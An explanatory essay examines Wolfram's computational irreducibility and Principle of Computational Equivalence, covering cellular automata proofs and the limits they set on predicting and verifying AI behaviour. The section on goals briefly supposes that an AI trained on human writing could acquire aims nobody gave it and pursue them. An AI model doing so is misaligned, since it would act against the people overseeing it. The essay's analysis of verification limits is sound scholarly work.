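# Stephen Wolfram's computational irreducibility and computational equivalence, applied to AI

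## What computational irreducibility and computational equivalence say

Stephen Wolfram, a physicist by training and the creator of Mathematica and Wolfram|Alpha, began work in the early 1980s on two ideas about the limits of prediction, computational irreducibility and the Principle of Computational Equivalence. He stated both most fully in his 2002 book *A New Kind of Science*. A process is computationally irreducible if nobody can find its outcome with substantially less work than running it step by step. The Principle of Computational Equivalence is the hypothesis that almost all processes that are not obviously simple perform computations of equivalent sophistication. Wolfram later applied both ideas to artificial intelligence and concluded that intelligence is nothing special, that no one can fully predict what a capable AI will do, and that no set of rules can guarantee that it does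 nothing bad. Those conclusions depend on what the two ideas assert and how much of them anyone has proved.

### Two simple rules

Both ideas grew out of experiments with cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a row or grid of cells. At each step, a fixed rule sets each cell's new state based only on its current state and those of its neighbours. In the simplest family, the cells form a single row, each cell is black (1) or white (0), and its neighbours are the cells immediately to its left and right. Three cells can have eight combinations of colours, and a rule assigns a new colour to each combination, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram numbers them from 0 to 255 by reading each rule's eight outcomes as a binary number.

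Under rule 90, the new cell is left XOR right, where XOR (exclusive or) gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Under rule 30, the new cell is left XOR (centre OR right), where OR gives 1 when at least one input is 1. Started from a single black cell, the two rules produce these rows:

| Step | Rule 90 | Rule 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 101 | 111 |
| 2 | 10001 | 11001 |
| 3 | 1010101 | 1101111 |
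| 4 | 100000001 | 110010001 |

Rule 90 has a shortcut. At each step a black cell in effect sends one copy of itself to the left and one to the right, and two copies that land on the same cell cancel. A cell's colour therefore depends on whether the number of paths leading to it from the original black cell is odd or even. A path of t moves that ends at position x contains (t+x)/2 moves to the right, so the number of paths is the binomial coefficient C(t, (t+x)/2). The cell at position x on step t is this number mod 2 when t+x is even, and 0 otherwise. C(t, k) is odd exactly when the binary form of t has a 1 in every place where the binary form of k has a 1. Finding a cell's colour on step one million this way means comparing two binary numbers of about twenty digits, whereas growing the pattern that far takes about a trillion cell updates.

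No comparable shortcut is known for rule 30. The left edge of its pattern shows some regularity, but the column of cells running down from the starting cell, which begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, looks random as far as anyone has computed it. Rules 30 and 90 are more alike than their patterns. Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, writes rule 30 as p + q + r + qr mod 2, where p, q and r are the left, centre and right cells. Without the product qr, this would be rule 150, which has a complete algebraic theory and, like rule 90, a quick formula. With the product, adding up the separate contributions of black cells no longer works, because the effect of one black cell depends on the cell beside it.

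### Universality and rule 110

A universal system can carry out any computation that any computer can, given a suitable starting state. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's idealised computer, has a head that moves along an endless tape, reading and writing symbols according to a finite table of instructions. Some Turing machines can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it, and these are the standard example of a universal system. Ordinary computers are also universal, apart from their limited memory.

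Rule 110, one of the 256 simplest automata, is universal. As Cook (2009) describes it in *A Concrete View of Rule 110 Computation*, a 0 becomes a 1 if the cell to its right is 1, and a 1 becomes a 0 if both its neighbours are 1. From many starting rows, the rule settles into a repeating background, across which small persistent patterns called gliders travel and collide. Matthew Cook's proof of universality uses these gliders as parts of a machine. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) sets out the proof's two steps. Cook first shows that a kind of program called a cyclic tag system can imitate a universal Turing machine, and then that rule 110 can imitate the cyclic tag system.

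A cyclic tag system has a string of 0s and 1s and a fixed list of blocks that it cycles through, one per step. At each step it deletes the first digit of the string and, if that digit was a 1, adds the current block to the end. In rule 110, groups of gliders represent the digits and blocks, and their collisions carry out the deleting and adding. The starting row has a central pattern, with one pattern repeating forever to its left and another to its right. Together the three encode the Turing machine and its tape.

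Cook's proof that rule 110 is universal requires an infinite, carefully built starting row. Rule 110 also has no provision for halting, as *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is undecidable* (2024) points out, so the user needs a separate convention for deciding when the answer has appeared. Only rule 110 and three simple transformations of it have such a proof. Wolfram expects rule 30 to be universal too, but sees in it none of the modular structures from which Cook built a computer. *Computing functions through the orbits of dynamical systems* (2026) contains a proof that rule 30 preserves information, in the sense that two rows differing in finitely many cells never evolve into the same row. This is at best weak evidence of universality, since rule 90 has the same property and is easy to predict.

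### From equivalence to irreducibility

According to the book's Principle of Computational Equivalence, almost all "processes that are not obviously simple can be viewed as computations of equivalent sophistication". This means that there is a highest level of computational sophistication, and that almost every process that does not look simple reaches it. "Process" covers anything that follows definite rules, so the principle puts rule 30, a hurricane and a human brain at the same level.

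Wolfram's main clue was universality, which computer scientists had once associated with elaborate machinery but which kept turning up in very small systems. In 2007, an undergraduate, Alex Smith, won $25,000 from Wolfram for proving that a particular tiny Turing machine is universal. Scientific American's *A New Kind of Science Author Pays Brainy Undergrad $25,000* reported that one employee of Wolfram's company and two paid consultants checked the details before a committee of eight mathematicians and computer scientists reviewed the proof. Such cases show that universality needs very little machinery. They are weaker evidence for "almost all", because people look for universality where they have some hope of proving it. Fifteen years after the book, Wolfram conceded that the principle "might not be true", and that rule 30 might be a fundamentally simpler computation than the flow of air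 in a hurricane.

Wolfram argues that irreducibility follows from the principle of computational equivalence. He starts from successes of theoretical science such as the formula for the position of a single planet orbiting a star, which gives the position on any date without tracing the orbit up to that date. But a prediction is itself a computation that some brain or computer has to carry out. For predictions to work in general, Wolfram argues, the predictor must reach the outcome before the system does, which requires more sophisticated computations than the system performs. Under the principle, no predictor can do this for a system whose behaviour is not obviously simple, because nothing is more sophisticated than such a system. There is therefore no general way to reach the outcome sooner. Systems with repetitive or nested behaviour, such as rule 90, remain reducible.

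The argument is weakest where it moves from sophistication to speed. Universality describes what a system can compute given unlimited time, but whether the system can be outrun depends on how much time it needs. Two universal systems can do the same task at very different speeds. For years, the only known way to run a Turing machine inside rule 110 took exponentially longer than the machine itself, so anyone could have outrun that computation by running the Turing machine directly. To reach irreducibility, Wolfram must also assume that complex-looking systems waste little computation. In the 2019 essay, he notes that universality guarantees only that suitable starting conditions exist, and implies nothing about a particular starting condition or about how long a particular result takes to compute.

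### What is proved

Three theorems from computer science bear on the matter, and they support parts of Wolfram's picture without adding up to the whole of it.

The oldest result is Turing's theorem that the halting problem is undecidable. The problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops, and "undecidable" means that no single program can give the correct yes-or-no answer in every case. Suppose some program H could. A programmer could then write a program D that takes any program as input, uses H to find out whether that program stops when fed its own text, and does the opposite. Fed its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, so H cannot exist. The same limit applies to universal automata: no program can answer every question of the form "will this starting row ever produce that pattern?" These questions concern an unbounded future. The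 state of rule 110 after a million steps can always be found by running it for a million steps, and the undecidability of the halting problem does not rule out a quicker way.

The time hierarchy theorem is closer to what Wolfram needs. It adds a time limit to the same self-defeating construction and shows that machines given more time can solve strictly more problems. Zwirn and Delahaye (2011), in *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility*, give the example of functions that can be computed in on the order of n² log² n steps but not in n². They conclude that no one can speed up a universal Turing machine on every program by more than a factor of about log² n, because the faster machine would also speed up programs for problems that provably have no faster solution. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, recount a similar argument by the physicist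 Seth Lloyd that any general method for finding out whether a decision-maker reaches a decision within time T, and which decision it reaches, must sometimes take longer than T.

No shortcut works for all inputs to a universal machine. This worst-case form of irreducibility is a theorem, but it doesn't show how common the hard inputs are, and it doesn't apply to one particular starting state, such as a single black cell.

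Turlough Neary and Damien Woods proved a more specific result for rule 110. The problem is to find the colour of one cell after running the rule from a given starting row for a number of steps comparable to the row's length. Running the rule solves this in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length, so the problem is in the class P. Neary and Woods proved that it is P-complete, which means that every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. Their proof relied on a faster simulation. According to *Small weakly universal Turing machines* (2007), they showed that rule 110 can imitate t steps of a Turing machine in on the order of t³ log t steps instead of exponentially many. Their 2011 survey, *The complexity of small universal Turing machines*, therefore calls the rule "efficiently universal". If someone found a drastic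 shortcut for rule 110, such as one that let many processors working in parallel get the answer in time proportional to a power of log t, then every problem in P would have one too. Most complexity theorists doubt that, but nobody has disproved it. A modest shortcut, such as one that reduced t² operations to t to the power 1.5, would be consistent with both the proof and the theorists' expectations.

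### The open question about rule 30

In 2019 Wolfram offered $30,000 for answers to three questions about the centre column of rule 30, grown from one black cell. Does the column ever become periodic? Do black and white cells occur equally often in the long run? Does computing the nth cell take at least on the order of n operations? The third question tests irreducibility in one concrete case. Finding the nth cell by running the rule takes on the order of n² cell updates. Wolfram has little doubt that a faster method is possible, but he suspects that none can take fewer than on the order of n operations.

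The evidence for this is a record of failed attempts. Wolfram applied many statistical tests of randomness to the column, enumerated whole classes of simple programs as further tests, and tried to train a neural network to predict it, all without success. The first billion cells include 500,025,038 black ones and 499,974,962 white ones. Failed attempts have misled people before. Wolfram's essay notes that mathematicians assumed until the 1990s that nobody could compute the nth digit of π without the earlier ones, but Simon Plouffe found a way in 1995 (though it still takes at least on the order of n operations). As Wolfram says, nearly all known lower bounds on the difficulty of particular computations are very weak, and amount to the observation that it takes about log n steps just to read the digits of n. The provable minimum is therefore of order log n steps, while the obvious method takes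 n².

Nobody settled the question in 2025 or 2026, though other long-standing mathematical problems were solved in those years. *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (September 2026) restates it as open and gives no lower bound for computing a centre cell. Researchers did make progress on the question about periodicity, which matters here because a periodic column would have an easy shortcut. Erica Jen had shown in 1986 that no two columns can both become periodic. Condrey (2026) proved in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* that no column ever becomes constant, whatever finite set of black cells the pattern starts from. The proof depends on the OR in rule 30. Rule 90 has no OR, and under it a white centre cell that starts with one black cell on each side stays white forever. Whether a column in rule 30 can become periodic with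 a period of two or more is still open.

### The missing definition

*A New Kind of Science* gives no exact definition of irreducibility, as Krumm and Müller observe, and one is hard to write, partly because the amount of work a computation takes depends on the machine. A Turing machine with one tape needs on the order of l² steps to check whether a string of length l is a palindrome, while a machine with two tapes needs only on the order of l. Any Turing machine can also be redesigned to run faster by any constant factor, so "substantially less work" has to refer to how the work grows. Any single outcome also has a shortcut, a program that just prints the answer, so irreducibility only makes sense for an unending series of outcomes.

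Zwirn and Delahaye also object to the common gloss that a predictor must pass through every state of the system. A program could compute a slightly altered version of each state and correct only the last one. It would skip the true intermediate states without being a shortcut. Their definition allows for such programs. Roughly, a function f is irreducible if every efficient program for f(n) has to compute something close to each of f(1), f(2), …, f(n−1) along the way. They prove that no program computes such a function faster than step-by-step simulation. Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, tightened the definition and worked through some cases. The function 3ⁿ is not irreducible, because repeated squaring skips most of the intermediate powers. A more promising candidate takes the kth binary digit of 3ᵏ for every k up to n, adds these digits and keeps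 the first bit of the total.

This definition makes the idea precise, but Wolfram's claim that irreducibility is everywhere remains unproved. Krumm and Müller remark that the definition involves so many choices of detail that it is unclear how many functions satisfy it. *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency* (2025) instead calls a system irreducible if, for almost all starting states, any prediction of step t takes time at least proportional to t. Irreducible systems then have no shortcuts by definition, and the difficulty is in showing that an actual system is irreducible. A proof that the system is universal would not be enough, because it concerns specially built starting states rather than almost all of them. Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011), in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, prefer a more modest reading, in which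 calling rule 30 irreducible means only that we know of no shortcut for it. Present evidence does not support a stronger claim about a particular system like rule 30.

### Pockets of reducibility

Even an irreducible process can have some features that a shortcut can predict. Wolfram calls these pockets of reducibility. In Rule 30, for example, cells at a fixed distance from the right-hand edge of the pattern follow a repeating sequence. *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (Nersissian, 2026) gives formulas for these sequences. The cell seven places in from the edge on step n is C(n+10, 14) + C(n+1, 9) + C(n, 16) mod 2, which repeats every 32 steps.

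Every centre cell lies at some distance from the edge, so these formulas could be used to compute the centre column, but that distance grows with n, and the formulas grow with it. According to *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata*, the uncompressed formula for the 20th diagonal has 105 terms and the one for the 44th has 64,939. Evaluating a finished formula takes little computation, but nobody has shown that constructing it takes less work than running the rule.

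In 2004, the physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld raised a broader challenge by asking what happens when the predictor gives up fine detail. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, they grouped the cells of an automaton into blocks of N and replaced each block with a single coarse cell. They then searched for a coarse rule such that running the original for N steps and then coarsening gives the same row as coarsening first and running the coarse rule once. Rule 146, for example, produces a random-looking pattern. But if its cells are grouped in threes, and a block counts as black only when all three cells are black, the blocks obey rule 128, under which black regions shrink from the edges at a steady rate. They found a coarse rule for 240 of the 256 rules. Israeli and Goldenfeld concluded that irreducibility is a poor measure of physical complexity,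 because physicists seldom want to know every detail.

Zwirn replies that these predictions leave out small-scale detail, and that some automata seem impossible to coarse-grain. Rule 30 was one of the 16 that Israeli and Goldenfeld could not coarse-grain, though they could not tell whether the cause was limited computing power or something deeper. Zenil and colleagues doubt that anyone can know such predictions will hold for all starting conditions and any number of steps. That doubt is fair for regularities observed only in a few runs, but it does not apply to exact coarse-graining, which passes a finite check over all possible blocks and so holds for every starting row. Wolfram had already allowed in his book for some "superficial reducibility" in irreducible systems. Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*,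 object that nobody has defined how superficial reducibility differs from real reducibility.

The 240 successes are also weaker evidence against Wolfram than they appear. Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible. Rule 110 is the only elementary rule in the study that has been proved universal, and the simple description found for it contains almost no information. The pattern 01010 can occur in a starting row but never arises afterwards, so a coarse cell that records only whether this pattern is present goes white and stays white. This prediction is exact, but it doesn't help anyone who wants the result of a computation that rule 110 is carrying out.

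## Why Wolfram holds that intelligence is not special

According to the Principle of Computational Equivalence, rule 110 and the human brain are equally sophisticated computationally. Wolfram infers that no special kind of process separates intelligent things from the rest of nature. He also infers that an AI trying to predict an irreducible process faces the same limit as a human scientist.

### The argument in the book

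In *Intelligence in the Universe*, a section of the book's last chapter, Wolfram starts from the common assumption that intelligence is related to the ability to perform sophisticated computations. That ability once seemed rare because it appeared to need long biological evolution or elaborate engineering. But if very simple rules can reach the highest level of computational sophistication, then intelligence in this sense should turn up "all over the place", including in the weather.

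Wolfram considers three further things that true intelligence might require, and finds each of them in systems that nobody calls intelligent. Learning and memory require only long-lasting structures that form in response to input and affect what happens later. A fluid produces such a structure when it carves a pattern into a solid surface. Adaptation occurs, at some level, whenever a system ends up satisfying a constraint, as when a fluid flowing around an obstacle minimises the energy it dissipates. Anyone who views a system as computing can also find abstraction in it, by regarding features of the computation as abstract representations of its input. Wolfram guesses that no general definition of intelligence exists, and that any workable definition will depend on details of human intelligence.

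Wolfram makes the same argument about life. Almost any general feature of living things also occurs in systems with very simple rules, so he expects that we would accept something as unquestionably alive only if it shared many details with life on Earth, such as proteins, cell membranes and perhaps even DNA. He also acknowledges that his view resembles animism, the old belief that a spirit like ours drives complex natural systems, and holds that the principle of computational equivalence revives this idea in computational terms.

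The three examples satisfy very weak versions of the properties. A groove in a rock records one thing about past flow, whereas a person can learn French and then chemistry. The mathematician and novelist Rudy Rucker made a related point in a 2006 exchange that appears in Rucker and Wolfram's *A Dialogue on Intelligence* (2012). Rucker agreed that most complex natural processes are universal and could in principle act like minds, but he saw nothing like the brain's well-organised access to memory in a cloud or a fluttering leaf. Friction and averaging wipe out the leaf's past states. A video of a person talking gives clues to when it was filmed, while a video of a branch in the wind gives few. The dialogue ends with Wolfram replying that he might get back to Rucker on that.

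### History and goals

Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, applies the argument to ChatGPT. He argues that humans are not "generally special", because many natural systems and simple programs compute at the same level, but are "specifically special" because of their biology, history and accumulated knowledge. An untrained neural network with ChatGPT's structure already computes and produces a kind of text, but nobody would find it meaningful. Training on billions of webpages adds what is specific to humans.

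Wolfram uses the same distinction to explain what is left for people to do. Any computational system, once started, just follows its rules, so its direction has to come from elsewhere. Human goals come from biological evolution and culture. To share them fully, a machine would have to take part in that history, which would include moving around and being mortal. A purely digital AI must therefore get its goals from outside. Wolfram expects AIs to form a civilisation with its own history one day, but he sees no reason to think people could still describe what it does in terms of goals they recognise.

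Equivalence alone doesn't support this conclusion about goals. A brain also follows its rules once started, so by Wolfram's own reasoning a person and an AI can differ only in their specifics. An AI trained on human writing has already absorbed a good deal of human history, and it might pick up aims from that writing that nobody deliberately gave it. Wolfram also reserves only one thing for humans, "almost by definition", which is deciding what humans would consider a goal, so an AI could pursue its own aims without contradicting him.

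### What universality leaves out

In Edge's *AI & The Future Of Civilization*, Wolfram describes many natural systems as roughly our equals in both computational and intellectual capability. The step from computational to intellectual equality is doubtful, because universality concerns what a system could compute given suitable preparation and enough time.

Some starting row makes rule 110 run a strong chess program, but all the knowledge of the game is in that row. Somebody would first have to write the program, translate it into a cyclic tag system and lay it out as gliders, and later decode the chosen move from a row of cells. Each move would also take a long time. The best published bound in the previous section was on the order of t³ log t steps of rule 110 for t steps of a Turing machine, and *Small weakly universal Turing machines* mentions an unpublished improvement to t² log t. For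 a Turing machine that takes a billion steps to choose a move, the better bound comes to about 3 × 10¹⁹ steps, ignoring constant factors. At a billion steps a second, that is almost a thousand years per move.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised the problem of encoding in *Book Review on A New Kind of Science* (2002). All the tiny universal machines then known needed their input in an extremely complicated form. Aaronson asked whether a very short program could solve a problem of interest, such as multiplying matrices, with the input in a standard form, and found no example in Wolfram's book. Without one, he argued, searching only among tiny programs replaces an impossible search for the right program with an impossible search for the right encoding. He also objected to the exponential slowdown that Neary and Woods later removed.

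The encoding is still complicated. Neary and Woods explain in their survey why a prepared background allows a universal machine to be so small. An ordinary small machine marks the program on its tape as it reads it and must then restore the marked symbols. If the program repeats endlessly along the tape, the machine can skip this step and go on to a fresh copy. Such machines are therefore simple partly because their starting state is more complicated.

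Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, made a broader objection in a 2002 review, *Reflections on Stephen Wolfram's A New Kind of Science*. He wrote that however long these automata run, their patterns do not turn into insects, people or Chopin preludes. He thought evolution was the missing ingredient, and that even a simple evolutionary algorithm produces a higher order of complexity. In his view, the two are computationally equivalent only in their hardware, and their software is plainly different.

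Wolfram's best reply is to accept the difference but attribute it to what he calls specifics and Kurzweil calls software, since Rule 110 can run an evolutionary algorithm if given the right starting row. This reply is consistent with the principle, but it makes the conclusion much weaker, because nearly everything people want to know when they ask whether a machine is intelligent now counts as a specific. It also leaves room for a general definition of intelligence that the book doesn't consider and that Rule 110 would meet very poorly: doing well at many different tasks with limited time and memory.

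Wolfram could answer that somebody has to choose the tasks, and that nothing can beat a storm at computing what that storm does next. This is a fair objection to any particular list of tasks, but it is weaker against abilities that would help with almost any goal, such as anticipating one's surroundings and changing plans when those surroundings change.

### Minds larger than ours

Wolfram has since paid much more attention to what sets brains apart. In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (May 2025), he asks what a mind with 100 trillion neurons could do, compared with our 100 billion. He says there would be little to discuss if the question were about computation in general, because systems reach the maximum level once they pass a low threshold. But brains do something "distinctly weaker". A human brain reduces signals from a few million sensors to a small stream of decisions about what to do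 next. Its working memory holds perhaps five to seven items, which is one reason people can't run long programs in their heads. Brains manage in an irreducible world by exploiting pockets of reducibility, and Wolfram thinks concepts and words correspond to these pockets.

A bigger brain could hold more concepts. Human languages have about 30,000 common words, whereas the activity inside today's neural networks can contain millions of clusters that might count as concepts. Wolfram suggests that a larger mind could use more words, follow more deeply nested sentences and control machines with more moving parts. People never managed to fly quadcopters, for example, until digital controllers did most of the flying. A larger mind could also connect distant fields of knowledge that no one person has time to learn. We might follow its conversation about as well as a dog follows a discussion of philosophy.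 But irreducibility would still limit it. Wolfram told Rucker in 2006 that some future states always remain out of reach with finite computing resources, however vast.

This essay is hard to reconcile with the book. It lists what seems to matter for a brain-like system: many inputs and few outputs, irreducible computation inside, training on the world as it is, and size relative to the number of relevant features of the world. None of these is specifically human. Wolfram once guessed that no general definition of intelligence exists, but this list comes close to one, and the weather does not fit it. Equivalence implies that an AI would not reach a higher level of computation than people, but it gives no reason to think that the AI could not surpass people as far as people surpass cats.

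The essay also weakens the claim that an AI's goals must come from outside. Wolfram suggests that our belief in purpose may be connected with the way a brain narrows everything to a single stream of decisions and actions. Yet he describes large language models as working in much the same way, turning a lot of input into one word, or piece of a word, at a time.

### Can an AI outrun an irreducible process?

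Wolfram's *Can AI Solve Science?*, from March 2024, extends the argument for irreducibility to AI predictors. He argues that AI can help find pockets of reducibility but can never "solve" science completely. The gap between sophistication and speed remains in this version.

Wolfram tested the idea on small neural networks. He trained one on part of a smooth curve, like the motion of a weight on a spring, and had it continue the curve. The network reproduced the part it was trained on but failed on the rest. More training helped little, and larger networks did better but still got it wrong. The shape of the wrong continuation depended on the activation function, the formula each node uses to turn its inputs into an output. Wolfram concludes that every network has assumptions built in. He adds that a network trained on many trigonometric functions would surely succeed, because its training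 would have included similar curves. The experiment doesn't bear on irreducibility, since the motion of a weight on a spring has a simple formula.

Wolfram tested the question more directly with a cellular automaton. He used a convolutional autoencoder, a network that compresses a grid of data and rebuilds a grid from the compressed form. The network had 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters. It was trained on 32 million examples of one automaton's evolution on a row 64 cells wide, learning to fill in the bottom half of each example from the top half. Wolfram then gave it new stretches, 64 cells wide and 64 steps long, and looked at the probabilities it assigned to different continuations.

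The network basically got simple patterns right, but on complicated ones it was often vaguely right and missed the details. Once a prediction went slightly off, everything after it got worse. Further training improved the results until they seemed to level off. But Wolfram noted that the error had sometimes dropped suddenly during training, and he could not rule out more such drops.

Irreducibility would lead us to expect this result, but a weak learner would produce it too. Even with only two colours, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible starting rows of 64 cells, so the network was trained on a tiny fraction of them. A better test would also train the same network on rule 90, which looks disordered from a random starting row but has a quick formula. If the network failed there too, the cause would be the network rather than irreducibility.

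An AI system of 2026 would probably instead write and run a program that applies the automaton's rule, which would get every cell right. Wolfram already acknowledged in his essay that an AI able to run the rule could predict everything, though only with a great deal of computation. Whether an AI can avoid that computation for the centre column of rule 30 remains as open a question as it was in 2019.

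### The mathematics of 2026

Wolfram also says in the 2024 essay that mathematics is hard because mathematicians keep running into irreducibility, and that neural networks are not good at such work without tools. In 2026, AI systems began to solve famous open problems in quick succession. In *What's the Future for Pure Math Research in the Age of AI?* (September 2026), Wolfram describes steady headlines about these results and growing talk of leaving mathematical research to AI.

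These results do not refute computational irreducibility, but they weaken the case for using it to forecast where AI will stall. Famous problems that had resisted mathematicians for decades looked like good candidates for where AI would fail, and AI systems have now solved some of them. A proof settles infinitely many cases with a finite argument, so any solved problem must have had a shortcut, and solved problems may all lie in pockets of reducibility. But that explanation is available after any success, and it would not have helped predict which problems AI would solve.

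Wolfram made most of his own computer discoveries by enumerating simple possibilities. He chose what to enumerate both when he found rule 30 in 1981 and when he found a single axiom for logic, with six operations, in 2000.

In the September essay, Wolfram argues that people who would leave research to AI misunderstand what mathematics is about. He recalls similar talk in 1988, when his company released Mathematica. The program took over symbolic integration, and mathematicians moved on to harder things. He grants that modern AI is very useful, especially because it has in effect read millions of papers where a person has read hundreds, and can easily try out combinations of their results. But he holds that great mathematics depends above all on the choice of questions, and that human imagination guides that choice.

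Solutions to well-known open problems cannot test this claim, because people had already chosen those problems. The comparison with Mathematica is weaker support than it looks, because a language model can propose conjectures, unlike a program that works out integrals. Better evidence against Wolfram would be a question that an AI raised unprompted and that mathematicians then pursued for its own sake. He could still reply that the question became part of mathematics only when people decided they cared about it.

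## Why Wolfram holds that AI behaviour cannot be guaranteed

If the only way to learn what an irreducible process does is to run it, nobody can say in advance everything that a capable AI will do. Wolfram concludes that nobody can promise such an AI is safe either. Wolfram made the argument in the March 2023 essay on ChatGPT, in roughly these steps:

1. An AI that makes full use of computation behaves irreducibly, and so does much of the world around it.
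2. Nobody can foresee everything that an irreducible system will do.
3. Rules written in advance therefore cannot guarantee that the AI will "never do anything bad", because some unforeseen case may always defeat them.
4. The only systematic way out is to make the AI reducible, which denies it the full power of computation.

Wolfram allows that people may still be sure of particular features of an AI's behaviour, since even irreducible systems have pockets of reducibility. But he doesn't think "does nothing bad" can be one of those features. For any realistic definition of "crazy", he writes, nobody could prove a theorem that an AI will never do anything crazy. He doesn't think tests can guarantee it either, because an AI that passes them all may later face something nobody tested, such as an unprecedented earthquake.

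### Bugs in very small programs

In *Towards a Theory of Bugs* (July 2026), Wolfram looked for unforeseen behaviour in programs small enough to list exhaustively. A program has a bug only relative to a specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do. Wolfram's main specification is that a Turing machine should add one to a number n. The machine starts with the binary digits of n on its tape and runs until its head moves to the right of where it started. The number then on the tape is its output.

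One machine with three internal states and two tape symbols returns n + 1 for every input n up to 6, but returns 9 for input 7. Normally its head sweeps left, carrying a digit where necessary, and comes back without changing anything. When the binary form of n ends in 111, the head makes extra moves on the way back and writes wrong digits. Another three-state machine works up to 14 but returns 20 for 15, and a four-state machine works up to 62 but returns 72 for 63. The latest first failure is at input 3 among two-state machines, 15 among three-state machines and 63 among four-state machines.

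Other specifications fail in the same way. One machine seems well behaved until input 42, when its tape use starts to grow without end. Another falls into an infinite loop at input 151.

Some of these surprising failures are predictable once the pattern is known. The first machine fails exactly when n leaves a remainder of 7 on division by 8, and Wolfram gives a formula for the size of the error, so anyone could work out every output without running the machine. The failure at 7 therefore shows that six or seven tests were too few, which is a weaker point than irreducibility. A better example is Wolfram's pair of machines that seem to compute the same function until they disagree at input 27, because their later disagreements form a complicated pattern.

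Wolfram's remarks on testing don't depend on each case being irreducible. Random tests find common failures, but failures can be arbitrarily rare. If a failure affects one input in a billion, a million random tests will miss it 99.9 per cent of the time. The test inputs may also share some regularity that excludes the inputs that cause failures. In simple programs, Wolfram has often found patterns that hold for thousands or millions of cases and then break. One short symbolic expression showed no sign of halting after 100,000 steps, but halted after 137,356,329.

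### Proofs that cover every input

In the same essay, Wolfram proves that some machines have no bugs. Seventeen two-state machines add one correctly for every input. They fall into three classes, and he gives proofs for all three. Adding one in binary means turning a 0 followed by some number m of 1s into a 1 followed by m 0s, so that 0111 becomes 1000. Wolfram writes the machine's rules as axioms. An automated theorem prover then shows that the machine works for the smallest m, and that if it works for one m it works for the next, so by mathematical induction this finite proof covers infinitely many inputs.

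A cellular automaton in the essay is a stronger example because its behaviour looks complicated. It starts with a block of n coloured cells and should finish with 2n. The number of steps it takes to settle fluctuates in a random-looking way around 9n, but Wolfram shows that it always succeeds. A white boundary around the pattern stays still or moves left, so the pattern can never spread. The boundary would stop for good only if one of the two colours inside died out, which cannot happen under rule 122, the rule for the interior. The interior may not be irreducible, since rule 122 sometimes imitates rule 90, but the proof that the automaton doubles its input does not depend on whether it is. Wolfram tested a similar automaton up to n = 100,000 and found no failure, but he did not find a proof that it always succeeds.

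Wolfram thinks such proofs will be of limited use because they become arbitrarily long for larger machines. He also sees no fundamental advantage in searching for a proof over running the machine, since either may never end. This is true when nobody knows whether the machine is correct, but when a proof exists, it covers every input, which no amount of running can do.

He also asks why anyone would run a program whose behaviour they could completely foresee. A sorting program shows one reason. Its author can prove that it always returns the same items in the right order, which is all a user wants to know about its general behaviour, but still has to run it to sort a million names.

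### From "unpredictable" to "no guarantee"

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, seems to support Wolfram's third step. It covers any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, and it shows that no single checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

The proof uses the halting problem. Suppose a checker could determine whether any given program ever outputs a number above 10. To find out whether a program P halts, a programmer could write a new program that runs P, discards its output and then outputs 11. The new program outputs a number above 10 exactly when P halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which no program can do.

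*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) concludes that evaluating any non-trivial alignment property of a universal AGI, an AI with general abilities, is undecidable. This is right for a checker that has to judge every possible AGI. It may still be possible to prove things about a particular AGI, and developers are free to choose one for which they can do so. The paper also uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that some true statements about an AI's safety have no proof within a given formal system, but the statement a developer cares about may not be one of them.

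A simple program shows the difference between predicting an output and bounding it. Let f be any program that takes a number x and, if it finishes, returns a number. A second program runs f on x for up to 1,000 steps. It returns the smaller of f(x) and 10 if f finishes in time, and 0 otherwise. Perhaps nobody can say which number will come out without running f, but it will never exceed 10, whatever f does, because the bound depends only on the second program's last step.

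The bound also limits the program's computing power less than Wolfram's fourth step suggests. The time limit rules out long computations, but it is there to ensure that the program always gives an answer. Without it, the outputs would still never exceed 10, and the program could answer any yes-or-no question that a computer can answer, using 1 for yes and 0 for no.

Wolfram would reply that "bad" has no such simple specification. The harm a number can do depends on how it is used, and even one no greater than 10 may be fatal as a dose. In the 2023 essay he considers two ways of telling an AI what to avoid. People could give it examples, but it would extrapolate from them in ways nobody can predict. Or they could write a precise description in a computational language, but covering every case would be hard, and nobody could work out all the consequences.

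This is a serious reply, but it rests mostly on the difficulty of defining "bad", which would be just as great for a machine whose every step people could predict. Irreducibility still matters because, even with a perfect definition of harm, somebody has to know whether an action will lead to it, and that depends on the environment. Wolfram has good grounds for doubting any guarantee that an AI will never cause harm of any kind, but he has not shown that narrower guarantees are impossible, and his own proofs are examples of them.

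### Guarantees without prediction

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy reaches a similar conclusion with a shorter argument. He supposes that a person could accurately predict the decisions of an AI smarter than any human. That person could then make the same decisions and would be as smart as the AI, which contradicts the assumption that the AI is smarter. Yampolskiy mentions Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility as related results, but his proof uses neither.

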